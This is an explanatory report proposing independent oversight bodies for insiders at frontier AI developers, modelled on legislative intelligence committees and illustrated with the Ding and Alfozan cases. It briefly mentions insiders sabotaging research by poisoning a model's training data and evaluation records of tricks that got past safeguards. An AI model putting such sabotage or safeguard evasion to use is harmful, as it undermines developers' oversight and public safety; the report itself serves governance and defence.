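# Oversight bodies for insiders with access to dangerous AI capabilities

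## People with access to dangerous AI capabilities, and why they need oversight

An oversight body for insiders is a small group, separate from line management, that can examine secret matters and judge the conduct of people with access to dangerous AI systems. Legislatures supervise intelligence agencies through roughly similar committees, and nuclear programmes vet and watch the staff who handle weapons. The proposal is to set up similar oversight at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a developer's sensitive systems or information, including employees, contractors, executives and outside evaluators. Former staff also count, because they still know what they learned.

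### What the access consists of

A chatbot runs on a model, which is a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers well. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable hardware can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it, and the developer cannot recall the copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safety measures. Developers therefore protect weights under graded security levels, which the section on supervising their use explains.

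The public version of a model refuses many harmful requests. Developers also keep versions that do not refuse, often called "helpful-only" models, because a test reveals little about what a model can do if the model declines to answer. Delaney and colleagues describe how Anthropic used such a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it withheld from general sale, in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Without stealing anything, a person with access to a safeguard-free model can ask for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen that the public version would refuse to give.

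That virology trial is an example of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help with serious harm. The results record which dangerous tasks the model does well, and may also record which questions drew out useful answers and which tricks got past the safeguards. The developer needs these details to fix the problems, but an attacker could use them as a guide. Test results are much easier to take than model weights, since a person can memorize the important parts.

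At first, only insiders can use a new model. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before making it public. During such periods, outsiders cannot independently discover a danger unless the developer gives them access.

### The kinds of insider

Job titles differ between companies, and so do permissions. The table gives the typical position.

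| Insider | What the person can reach | What the person remembers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Code, training systems, sometimes the weights | How the system works and which methods failed |
| Evaluator | Safeguard-free models, test questions, results | Which dangerous tasks the model can do, and how to get it to do them |
| Security administrator | Access lists, keys and logs, often with the power to change them | Where the defences are thin |
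| Contractor | Whatever the job touches, from test data to the meeting rooms | Fragments, some of them valuable |
| Outside assessor | Unreleased models and confidential findings, for the length of a review | Weaknesses of several competing developers |
| Executive | Few systems directly, but almost any of them by giving an order | Strategy, and risks the company has not disclosed |
| Former employee | Nothing, if the company closed every account and the person kept no copies | Everything learned in the earlier job |

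Contractors are easy to overlook. In an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Georgia Wells, Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky write that OpenAI has told its employees to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff.

Former employees are already the subject of legal disputes, though so far over ordinary trade secrets. OpenAI alleges that an employee who returned to Apple after six months had moved more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, and Apple makes similar accusations about people who left for OpenAI. Each company denies the other's claims, and *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) notes that neither has proved its allegations of theft in court. The files concern consumer hardware, but someone leaving an evaluation team could take test results the same way.

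### Four problems

People with this access can cause harm in four ways, and the remedies differ.

1. Theft or leaking: someone takes weights, files or test results out of the company, or passes on what they know.
2. Misuse of a model: someone uses a model they may lawfully reach for a purpose nobody approved, such as planning a cyberattack.
3. Concealment by management: the company learns that a model is dangerous, and the people in charge keep it from those who ought to know.
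4. Misuse by leaders: the people in charge turn the model to their own ends.

Delaney and colleagues divide the harms differently, into copying model weights, catastrophic misuse, and sabotage of the developer's own research, for example by poisoning the next model's training data. In this report, sabotage counts as misuse. They describe insider threats as employees or contractors with privileged access who misuse, take or maliciously alter internal models. That description fits staff who steal or misuse models much better than it fits managers who hide a danger.

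In the two best-documented criminal cases at AI developers, insiders took or allegedly took information. No one has alleged that either case involved model weights, models without safeguards, or evaluation results. The cases are still the best available record of how a developer finds out about such an insider and what the courts then do.

### Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer on the systems behind its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of this material to the jury. The trade secrets covered Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

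According to prosecutors, Ding pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them (The Hacker News, *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup*, 2026). Around June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young company in China, and in 2023 he founded his own company there. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either.

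ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports, citing court documents, that a Google investigator confronted Ding about some uploads in December 2023, and that Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plan to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned soon after that he had pitched his company to investors in China, and prosecutors alleged that a colleague had scanned his badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

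A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors widened the case in February 2025. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that they would benefit the Chinese government.

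The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. He called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*).

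His lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them, and that Google "chose openness over security". The jury did not accept this defence. The argument deserves more attention as a description of Google's file permissions than it got as a legal argument, because a company that lets thousands of people read a file has to watch all of them.

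### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The second case is still open, and most of what follows is allegation. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

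According to the complaint described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had toilet paper around it, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that someone had put it there on about 28 September. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that prosecutors say he entered the room on 5 October and checked behind the television. It also reports that security staff found a second, similar device later that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

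Prosecutors have since made further allegations, which The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes. In a filing of 23 November, they said his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". They also said he had uploaded some recordings to a file-sharing service and was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

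Alfozan has not been charged with spying. In the week before his bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At the hearing, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements, along with Judge Alex Tse's remark that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to reverse that decision, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing on their request is set for 3 December 2026. The trial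 is scheduled to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence wants to postpone it.

The defence says that Alfozan has no covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that his lawyers described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. OpenAI said in a statement that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026).

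### Why a security team is not enough

In both cases the company's own employees discovered what was happening. About 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and the confrontation. OpenAI's staff found the recorder within about two days of its apparent installation, although the recording had been going on for weeks if the later filing is right. Better permissions and closer monitoring would help in such cases, and a security team that answers to management is well placed to provide them because management wants the thief caught. Management can give the team cameras, logs and the power to suspend people, and the same tools work against an employee who misuses a model without safeguards.

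Suppose an evaluation finds that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and the chief executive decides to release the model anyway without disclosing the finding. The security team may well know, but it reports to that executive, who can cut its budget or dismiss its head. Because the team's ordinary job is to stop confidential results from leaking, its logs and cameras also make it harder for an evaluator to warn someone outside the company.

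Misuse by leaders is even harder to prevent. An executive who wants to use a safeguard-free model to break into a competitor's systems can get access without stealing the model, by ordering an administrator to grant it and keep the project out of the usual logs. Requiring two people to approve the access does little good if both of them report to him.

Other checks on management include state law and the security chief, who can refuse an instruction or go to the board. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most capable models, require developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, and that developers keep wide discretion over what their risk reports contain. Management therefore controls much of what outsiders learn about its conduct. A board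 is similarly limited if it sees only what executives bring to it.

There is a proven case of theft, but the argument about concealment and misuse by leaders rests mainly on who reports to whom. The staff warnings that OpenAI ignored, covered in the section on reporting wrongdoing, are a related but separate problem. An oversight body would not have carried out the search behind the television, but it could ask, before a theft, why thousands of employees can open the file. It could also give people somewhere to report problems caused by those in charge.

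### What an oversight body does

A group needs five functions to do this. A committee that lacks one may still be useful, but it will predictably miss some problems.

1. Seeing. Its members can examine secret material, including evaluation results and access logs, without depending on an executive to select it for them.
2. Deciding on access. It sets or approves the rules on who may reach weights, safeguard-free models and dangerous results, and it can refuse an executive.
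3. Supervising use. It checks what people do with their access once they have it, since an engineer may be trustworthy when hired and under pressure three years later.
4. Hearing complaints. Staff and former staff can bring it a concern that involves secrets without first asking the managers they are complaining about.
5. Reporting. It tells someone outside management what it has found, in a form that does not itself give the secret away.

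Reporting can conflict with secrecy even in routine matters. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published account could show a malicious insider how to get around those defences.

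## How intelligence oversight committees are composed and bound to secrecy

For most of the Cold War, a few senior members of Congress supervised the Central Intelligence Agency informally, and several of them preferred not to know much. That changed after December 1974, when Seymour Hersh revealed in the *New York Times* that the agency had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The next month the Senate set up a temporary inquiry under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Church Committee had eleven senators and, at its height, about 150 staff.

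The Church Committee's investigators documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, as well as years of secretly opening Americans' mail and an FBI campaign to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. They also found that Congress had rarely asked what the agencies were doing. The committee's final report of April 1976 recommended a permanent successor. The Senate created one the following month, and the House of Representatives created its own in July 1977.

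The House had run its own inquiry, led by Otis Pike and with thirteen members. In January 1976 the House voted to withhold Pike's report until the president had cleared it, but within weeks the *Village Voice* printed long extracts. Investigators never established who had leaked the report.

### Seven committees compared

Other democracies followed, often after scandals of their own, with different designs. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) takes its present form from the *Justice and Security Act 2013* and its first schedule, *The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament*. The ISC's staffing figures are in its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The main rules for the other bodies are in Senate Resolution 400, Rule X of the House of Representatives, and acts passed in Canada (2017), Germany (2009), Norway (1995) and Belgium (1991), with later amendments.

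| Committee | Members | Who appoints and removes them | Term | Qualifications and clearance | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ISC | 9 | The prime minister nominates; each House appoints its own members and can remove them | One Parliament, renewable | MPs and peers, no ministers; bound by official secrets law | 15.1 posts and £1.84 million in 2013; 9 posts and £1.425 million in 2024/25 |
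| US: Senate committee | 17 in the Congress elected in 2024 | Senate party leaders choose | No limit since 2004 | Senators, some from four related committees; no clearance needed | Cleared professional staff, on the Senate's budget |
| US: House committee | About 25 | The Speaker | Normally four Congresses in any six | Representatives, some from four related committees; no clearance needed | Cleared professional staff, on the House's budget |
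| Canada: NSICOP | Up to 11 | The cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation; it can dismiss them at will | Until the next dissolution | MPs and senators, no ministers; clearance and oath | A small secretariat, on government money |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Between 9 and 13 in recent terms | The Bundestag elects; a member who leaves the party group or joins the government loses the seat | Until the next Bundestag elects a new panel | Members of the Bundestag; no clearance needed | A permanent representative and cleared staff, on the Bundestag's budget |
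| Norway: EOS Committee | 7 | The parliament elects | Up to five years, renewable once | No sitting MPs and no former staff of the services; highest clearance | Its own secretariat, on parliament's budget |
| Belgium: Committee I | 3 | The lower house appoints and can dismiss | Six years, renewable | Law degree and relevant experience; the chair must be a magistrate; top clearance | Its own registrar and investigators, on parliament's budget |

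### Who chooses the members

Under the UK's *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, the prime minister appointed all nine members of the intelligence oversight committee and picked its chair, after consulting the leader of the opposition. Since 2013, the prime minister has only nominated members. Each House of Parliament makes the appointments, and the members elect their own chair. The prime minister can still keep a critic off the committee by not nominating them.

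That difference mattered in July 2020. Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the committee. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the chair with the votes of opposition members, and his party suspended him from its parliamentary group the same day. He remained chair until the dissolution of Parliament in 2024, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The Commons could have voted to remove him from the committee, but the government did not hold a vote. Years earlier, according to the text on Lewis's website, a minister had moved that the Commons remove him because he had already resigned and the seat needed filling.

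Canada's prime minister has more control over who sits on the committee. The Governor in Council appoints the members of the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), according to Canada Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court of Canada defines the scope of parliamentary privilege*. In practice, the Governor in Council is the cabinet. Courthouse News describes NSICOP as an agency of the executive branch that reports to the Prime Minister's Office. So the prime minister recommends the people who review the government's secret work and can have them dismissed.

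Control by a legislature also carries risks. In January 2023 Speaker Kevin McCarthy kept two prominent Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, off the US House intelligence committee. Two years later his successor, Mike Johnson, replaced the committee's chair, Mike Turner, a fellow Republican. In Germany, each candidate for the oversight panel needs votes from a majority of all Bundestag members, and nominees of the far-right AfD have repeatedly failed to get them. Even if excluding the AfD is prudent, a majority could use the same rule to exclude any opposition party.

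The chief executive of an AI developer would be in roughly the prime minister's position. A chief executive who could nominate members could exclude likely critics. The power to dismiss members at will would be worse, because every member would know that a harsh finding could get them removed.

### Politicians or appointed experts

A committee of sitting politicians has authority that appointed experts lack. American senators vote on the agencies' budgets, can change the laws that govern the agencies, and decide whether to confirm their directors, so an agency head who misleads them takes a risk. Belgium's Committee I, made up of appointed experts, can investigate and make recommendations, but it needs parliament or a minister to act on them.

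Politicians have less time for oversight, however. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC) reported that it held 35 full meetings and made one visit to the intelligence community in the two years to March 2025. Its members also had to deal with constituents, party duties and legislation. The three members of Belgium's committee work full time. Norway's serve part time, but they have a permanent secretariat and regularly inspect the services.

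Elections interrupt the work too. The ISC's members left office when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and Britain had no new committee until 16 December. After the December 2019 election, the gap lasted until the following July. Filling a single vacancy can also take months: Maria Eagle gave notice in September 2023 that she would step down, and the Commons appointed her replacement in January 2024. In Germany, the old panel keeps working until the new Bundestag elects its successor. A body supervising an AI developer could adopt the same rule for members whose terms expire, so that a chief executive couldn't suspend oversight by delaying nominations.

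Expertise is easier to require of appointees than of elected politicians. Belgian law requires appointees to have a law degree and years of relevant experience, and the chair must be a magistrate. A parliament usually has to choose from its elected members, although Britain can also draw on the unelected House of Lords. The present ISC includes Baroness Brown of Cambridge, an engineer, and Lord West, a retired admiral who once ran Defence Intelligence.

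West's career also shows why expertise and independence can conflict, since Defence Intelligence is one of the organisations the ISC oversees. Norway avoids the problem by barring anyone who has worked in the services, but this also excludes people with inside knowledge. The same rule would do more harm to an AI oversight body, because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them. Barring people who work for the developer under review, own shares in it or recently worked there would be more practical than a lifetime exclusion.

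Experts are more independent than politicians, though the difference is easy to overstate. An MP may want promotion from the prime minister whose agencies he is examining, while a Belgian magistrate has a career elsewhere. But political parties still choose the magistrate, and because her term is renewable, she has a reason to please them as it nears its end. A single long term would remove that reason.

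### Who employs the staff

Part-time members see mostly what their staff find for them, so it matters who employs the staff. Officials of the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) work for the committee, but the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, employs them. In 1994 the committee oversaw only the three main agencies. In 2013 its remit expanded to include two units inside the Cabinet Office, so it began overseeing part of the department that employed its staff.

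Both sides agreed in 2013 that this could not continue. A plan to move the office to Parliament failed, and the government promised safeguards in the meantime. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament complains that in recent years the Cabinet Office has ignored those promises completely and put the staff under "exceptional pressure". In March 2024 the members decided unanimously to set up an independent office, which will probably require a change in the law.

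The allegation of interference comes from the committee, which is a party to the dispute, but the staffing figures are harder to contest. Between 2013 and 2024/25 the Cabinet Office cut the committee's posts from 15.1 to 9 and its budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million, with a further cut to £1.363 million in the next year's allocation. Over the same period the Joint Intelligence Organisation, one of the two Cabinet Office units under review, grew from just over 50 staff to 116. The committee reports that it was at times unable to perform its statutory functions.

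The Cabinet Office has since agreed to the funding increase the committee asked for, as the minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in a written answer of 15 April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). The money will help with recruitment, but the Cabinet Office could also withdraw it. An AI developer that paid an oversight body's staff from its own ordinary budget would have the same power, and could weaken the body by cutting its funding without ever refusing a request for a document.

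### How members keep secrets

Oversight only works if the agencies believe that the committee will keep their secrets. Vetting, which checks a member's affiliations, interests and vulnerabilities, is one way to persuade them. DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on the control of security services, argues that vetting done properly builds confidence between overseers and agencies. It reports that in Latvia the Constitution Protection Bureau does the checks and one of its divisions decides on the clearance. In Hungary, the Constitution Protection Office does the checks, and its director or the interior ministry decides.

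Both of these offices are security services, and a service that can reject its own overseers can turn away a troublesome one and cite reasons that nobody else may read. An AI oversight body would have the same problem if the developer's security team cleared its members. A government vetting agency or an outside firm could clear them instead, with a right of appeal.

Members of the American intelligence committees need no security clearance, on the theory that voters have already chosen them, but their staff do. Before seeing classified information, representatives must swear an oath not to disclose it. The Constitution protects members of both chambers from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court held the next year that the courts could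 not punish him for it. The Senate can discipline its own members, including by expelling them.

Members of Britain's ISC can be prosecuted for leaks under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*. The Act makes it an offence for anyone who "is or has been" a member of the security and intelligence services to disclose information about security or intelligence without lawful authority. The same rule covers a "notified person", meaning someone whom a minister has told in writing that the provision applies to them. ISC members are notified persons, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019) explain. A notice lasts five years, and ministers can renew it. Prosecutors need not show that a leak did any damage.

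The words "has been" matter because former members still remember what they learned in office. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The ISC considers that far too low for the most serious disclosures and has long asked for reform, although its own members are subject to the Act.

Under Schedule 1 to the 2013 Act, with narrow exceptions, the ISC may also publish what it hears in private only through its official reports, and may not pass the information to anyone it thinks likely to publish it. But the 1989 Act does not expressly remove the protection for speech in Parliament that goes back to the Bill of Rights of 1689, so a British member who revealed a secret in debate would probably escape prosecution, though their career might suffer.

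### Alford v. Canada

Members of Canada's NSICOP must obtain a security clearance and agree not to disclose what they learn. Mondaq's *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, an article by the law firm BLG, explains the two main provisions of the 2017 Act. Section 11 forbids members to disclose information they obtained through the committee if a government department is taking measures to protect it. Section 12 prevents current and former members from claiming parliamentary immunity in a case over such a disclosure, even if they made it on the floor of the House. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison, according to Global News' *Canada’s top court upholds limits on key privilege for spy watchdog members*.

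Ryan Alford, a law professor at Lakehead University, challenged section 12 because he feared it would stop parliamentarians from exposing government abuses. A judge first dismissed his case because he had no personal stake in it, but the Court of Appeal for Ontario let him proceed in 2019 as a matter of public interest. In *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)*, Fregeau (2022) agreed that Parliament could not restrict its members' immunity in this way without amending the constitution. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in 2024.

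On 1 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed Alford's appeal by eight votes to one. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2026), Justice Malcolm Rowe reasoned that the constitution gives Parliament the power to define its own privileges, including by limiting them. Parliament may not use this power to undermine its own role as a legislature. In his view, section 12 stays well short of that because it binds only those who choose to join the committee and covers only confidential information they obtain there.

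Alford had called the law "revolutionary and unprecedented", as Narcity's *Court affirms law curbing spy watchdog members* reports, and objected to jailing a member for a statement in debate. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *SCC upholds Trudeau-era law that limits MPs freedom of speech* also treats the restriction as severe. Justice Suzanne Côté, the lone dissenter, thought the restriction reached much further than it appeared to. Sud.ua's *Верховный суд Канады поддержал закон об ответственности за разглашение секретных данных*, relaying Courthouse News, reports her view that it damages the separation of powers and may keep members from fully representing their voters. Macfarlane, in *The Supreme Court preserves parliamentary privilege, and constitutional coherence*, was relieved by the decision but accepted that the Act is in one sense novel.

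The majority's position seems sound as constitutional law, but section 12 has a weakness as a design for oversight. Members' consent does not fix it, because they accept a seat before they know what they will find. A member who later learns of a serious crime can include it in a report to the prime minister, but has nowhere else to take it if the prime minister is the problem. Other parliamentarians keep their freedom of speech, but they cannot raise the matter because they do not know about it.

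Under German law, members of the oversight panel must keep its secrets even after they leave, but two thirds of those present can vote to let members publicly assess a particular matter. The committee makes this decision, so no single member has to choose between staying silent and committing a crime. Members of a private AI oversight body would have no parliamentary immunity, and their duty of secrecy would come mainly from a contract. A lawful way to take a finding outside the company would therefore have to be in that contract before anyone signed it.

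### Does small size help?

People who favour small committees usually argue first that they are less likely to leak, and the arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it during a term. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% for three people, 9% for nine and 22% for twenty-five.

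A committee of nine whose fifteen staff see the same papers as its members has about a 21% risk of a leak. Cutting the committee to five members lowers the risk only to 18%. Once a committee has a competent staff, limiting who reads the most sensitive documents does more good than removing a few members.

The historical record does not show that a committee's size determines how well it keeps secrets either. The Church and Pike committees, with eleven and thirteen members, investigated the same agencies in the same year. Pike's committee had worse relations with the White House, and its report leaked. The Church Committee published its findings on assassination plots openly, over President Ford's objections. Members of permanent committees do sometimes leak. Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unreleased draft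 on the Iran–Contra affair. Because a leak takes only one member, a committee of five could easily have had the same problem.

A second argument is that officials speak more candidly to a small group. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, because outsiders cannot compare what an agency told nine people with what it would have told twenty-five. The law can also encourage candour by protecting witnesses. For example, evidence that a witness gives the ISC in good faith cannot be used against them in criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings.

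Small committees have less expertise to draw on. The nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament will not between them know enough about surveillance law, satellites, cyber operations and accounting, and the committee reports that it needs outside specialists but lacks the posts to bring them in. An AI oversight body would have to read biological test results, access logs and employment contracts, and three members would struggle to do that without a lot of help.

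Small groups are also easier to capture, meaning that the organisation under review wins over its reviewers. The ISC can act with three members present, so two votes can settle a matter. With four present, the chair and one ally can settle it, because the chair has a casting vote in a tie. Even without bribery, two members who have come to like the people they oversee could decide a matter on a day when the sceptics are away.

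Much then depends on the chair, who usually also controls the agenda. Speaker Johnson replaced Turner as chair of the House committee but left most of its seats unchanged. Such a change is harder in Britain, where the committee's members elect the chair. Germany adds a simple protection by allowing any single member to demand a meeting of the panel.

For an AI developer, a committee of about seven or nine members with its own security-cleared staff seems reasonable, though the record contains no evidence that seven members work better or worse than eleven. A quorum of three would concern me more than the exact size of the committee.

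## What intelligence committees could see, and where they failed

Legislators cannot ask about a programme they have never heard of, so the US National Security Act requires the president to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" without waiting to be asked. This duty covers significant failures and significant operations that have not yet begun. If the agencies withhold information, the committees can subpoena documents and witnesses.

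In Britain, the ISC relies more on requests. Under the 2013 Act, the agencies must supply the information it asks for unless a minister refuses. A minister can refuse on national security grounds if the material is sensitive, for example because it identifies a source. The ISC may examine a particular operation only if the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agencies volunteer the information.

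Norway's EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security, can demand entry to the services' premises and search their computer systems directly. It carried out 18 inspections in 2025, according to its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), although most members work only about one day a week. It does not tell the services which searches it runs. An official who objects to a request can have the objection recorded but must still comply, and deliberate refusal carries up to a year in prison. Current and former officials must testify about anything they experienced in their work, but prosecutors cannot use that testimony against them without their consent.

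| | United States | Britain | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agencies must volunteer | Intelligence activities in general, including failures and planned operations | Nothing in general, though they may volunteer anything | Nothing in general, but the committee asks them to report their own errors at inspections |
| What the committee can obtain | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Information it asks for; it cannot compel witnesses | Files, premises, equipment and testimony |
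| Who can refuse | In practice the president, by restricting briefings or claiming executive privilege | A minister | Ministries on most subjects, and the foreign intelligence service for its most sensitive material |
| Who decides what the public may read | The executive, unless Congress overrules it | The prime minister, after consulting the committee | The service or ministry that classified the information |

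Norway's foreign intelligence service may withhold from the EOS Committee, parliament's oversight body, what the service defines as "particularly sensitive information", such as the identities of human sources and details of its riskiest operations abroad. Parliament accepted this restriction in 1999 and kept it in 2017. The committee regularly learns how much material is in this category, and it can read a file once the service no longer classifies it this way. In 2019 and 2020 it reviewed 19 such cases, some years old, and reported no sign that the service had exceeded its powers. Delayed access is a reasonable way to protect a source, but it would be of little use in overseeing a dangerous AI model that a company plans to release next week.

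The exemption for ministries is a bigger problem. On most subjects, ministry officials need only answer in writing, and the committee cannot demand the ministries' internal documents. The committee can therefore establish what a service did without being able to show who in government wanted it done. An AI oversight body that could search evaluation files but not executives' messages would have similar difficulty showing that management had concealed something.

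### Who redacts the report

Before a report by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) reaches Parliament, the prime minister can remove anything he or she thinks would damage the agencies' work, and the report must then state that something is missing. In Norway the services check draft passages about themselves, and the committee must accept their decisions on what is classified. A Norwegian who complains of unlawful surveillance learns only whether the complaint was justified. The US Senate has more formal power because it can vote to publish secret material over the president's objection, though it has never done so.

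In 2026 the House of Commons gave the ISC the final say over some redactions to documents MPs had demanded about the government's appointment of Lord Mandelson as ambassador to Washington. The ISC decided what to remove to protect national security or international relations. Paul reports in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog* that the committee ruled on 337 documents. It then complained that the government was making other redactions, which the committee did not control, "far too broadly", such as those of personal data, and was withholding a vetting file without the authority to do so.

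On 5 November the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, Little (2026), told the ISC's chair in a letter that the police had cleared further documents for publication and that officials would check whether any needed to go to the committee. She expected to finish before Parliament's Christmas recess.

### Telling only eight people

The US president must normally inform both congressional intelligence committees before a covert action, meaning an operation that hides the US government's role. Since 1980, however, the law has let the president tell only eight members of Congress in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". This group, known as the Gang of Eight, consists of the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

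After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration used similarly restricted briefings for a programme in which the National Security Agency intercepted Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The Congressional Research Service later doubted that restricting these briefings was lawful, since the exception covers only covert action. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing in July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

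Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices, and the programme continued. Most of his colleagues learned of the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005. He could not ask an engineer how the interception worked or get a lawyer's opinion on whether it was legal. He could have tried to cut the programme's funding, but he would have needed votes from senators who were not allowed to know why. Once the story broke, President Bush defended the programme partly by pointing out that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. The briefings therefore gave the White House some political cover, even though Rockefeller had had no real chance to object.

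Private objections sometimes work. *Time* magazine reported in 2004 that Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, had helped persuade the White House to scale back a plan to covertly support candidates in Iraq's election. An experienced politician could easily judge that plan without help. Judging whether a biological evaluation was sound would be much harder, and a director who heard the result in confidence and could not show it to a biologist would be in Rockefeller's position.

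Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The president must now give the other committee members at least a general description of a restricted finding, and after 180 days must either give them access to it or explain in writing why not. The rest of the committee therefore knows there is a finding to ask about, although the eight still have no right to bring in their own experts.

### The CIA's search of Senate computers

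In March 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began a full study of the CIA's secret prisons and the brutal interrogations there. The CIA had started using the harshest methods in 2002, and until September 2006 it briefed only the committee's leaders about them. It briefed the other members only hours before President Bush acknowledged the prisons on television.

The CIA would not send its records to the Senate. It made the committee's investigators work in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it ran, with a separate drive for the committee. Contractors read every document before the investigators saw it. The investigators eventually received more than six million pages, but according to Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the committee, the CIA took back about 920 documents in 2010 without telling them.

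Among the files, the investigators also found drafts of an internal CIA review that contained many of the same criticisms as their own. They later took part of a printed copy to the committee's safe in the Senate. The CIA considered the review privileged, and in January 2014 its director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that the agency had searched the committee's drive to find out how the investigators had got it. The CIA's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the investigators. Feinstein said the committee's study named this lawyer more than 1,600 times.

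Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked Senate computers. In July 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's drive, and that the request for a criminal investigation was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side. A review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment, partly because the CIA and the committee had never agreed on clear rules for using the network.

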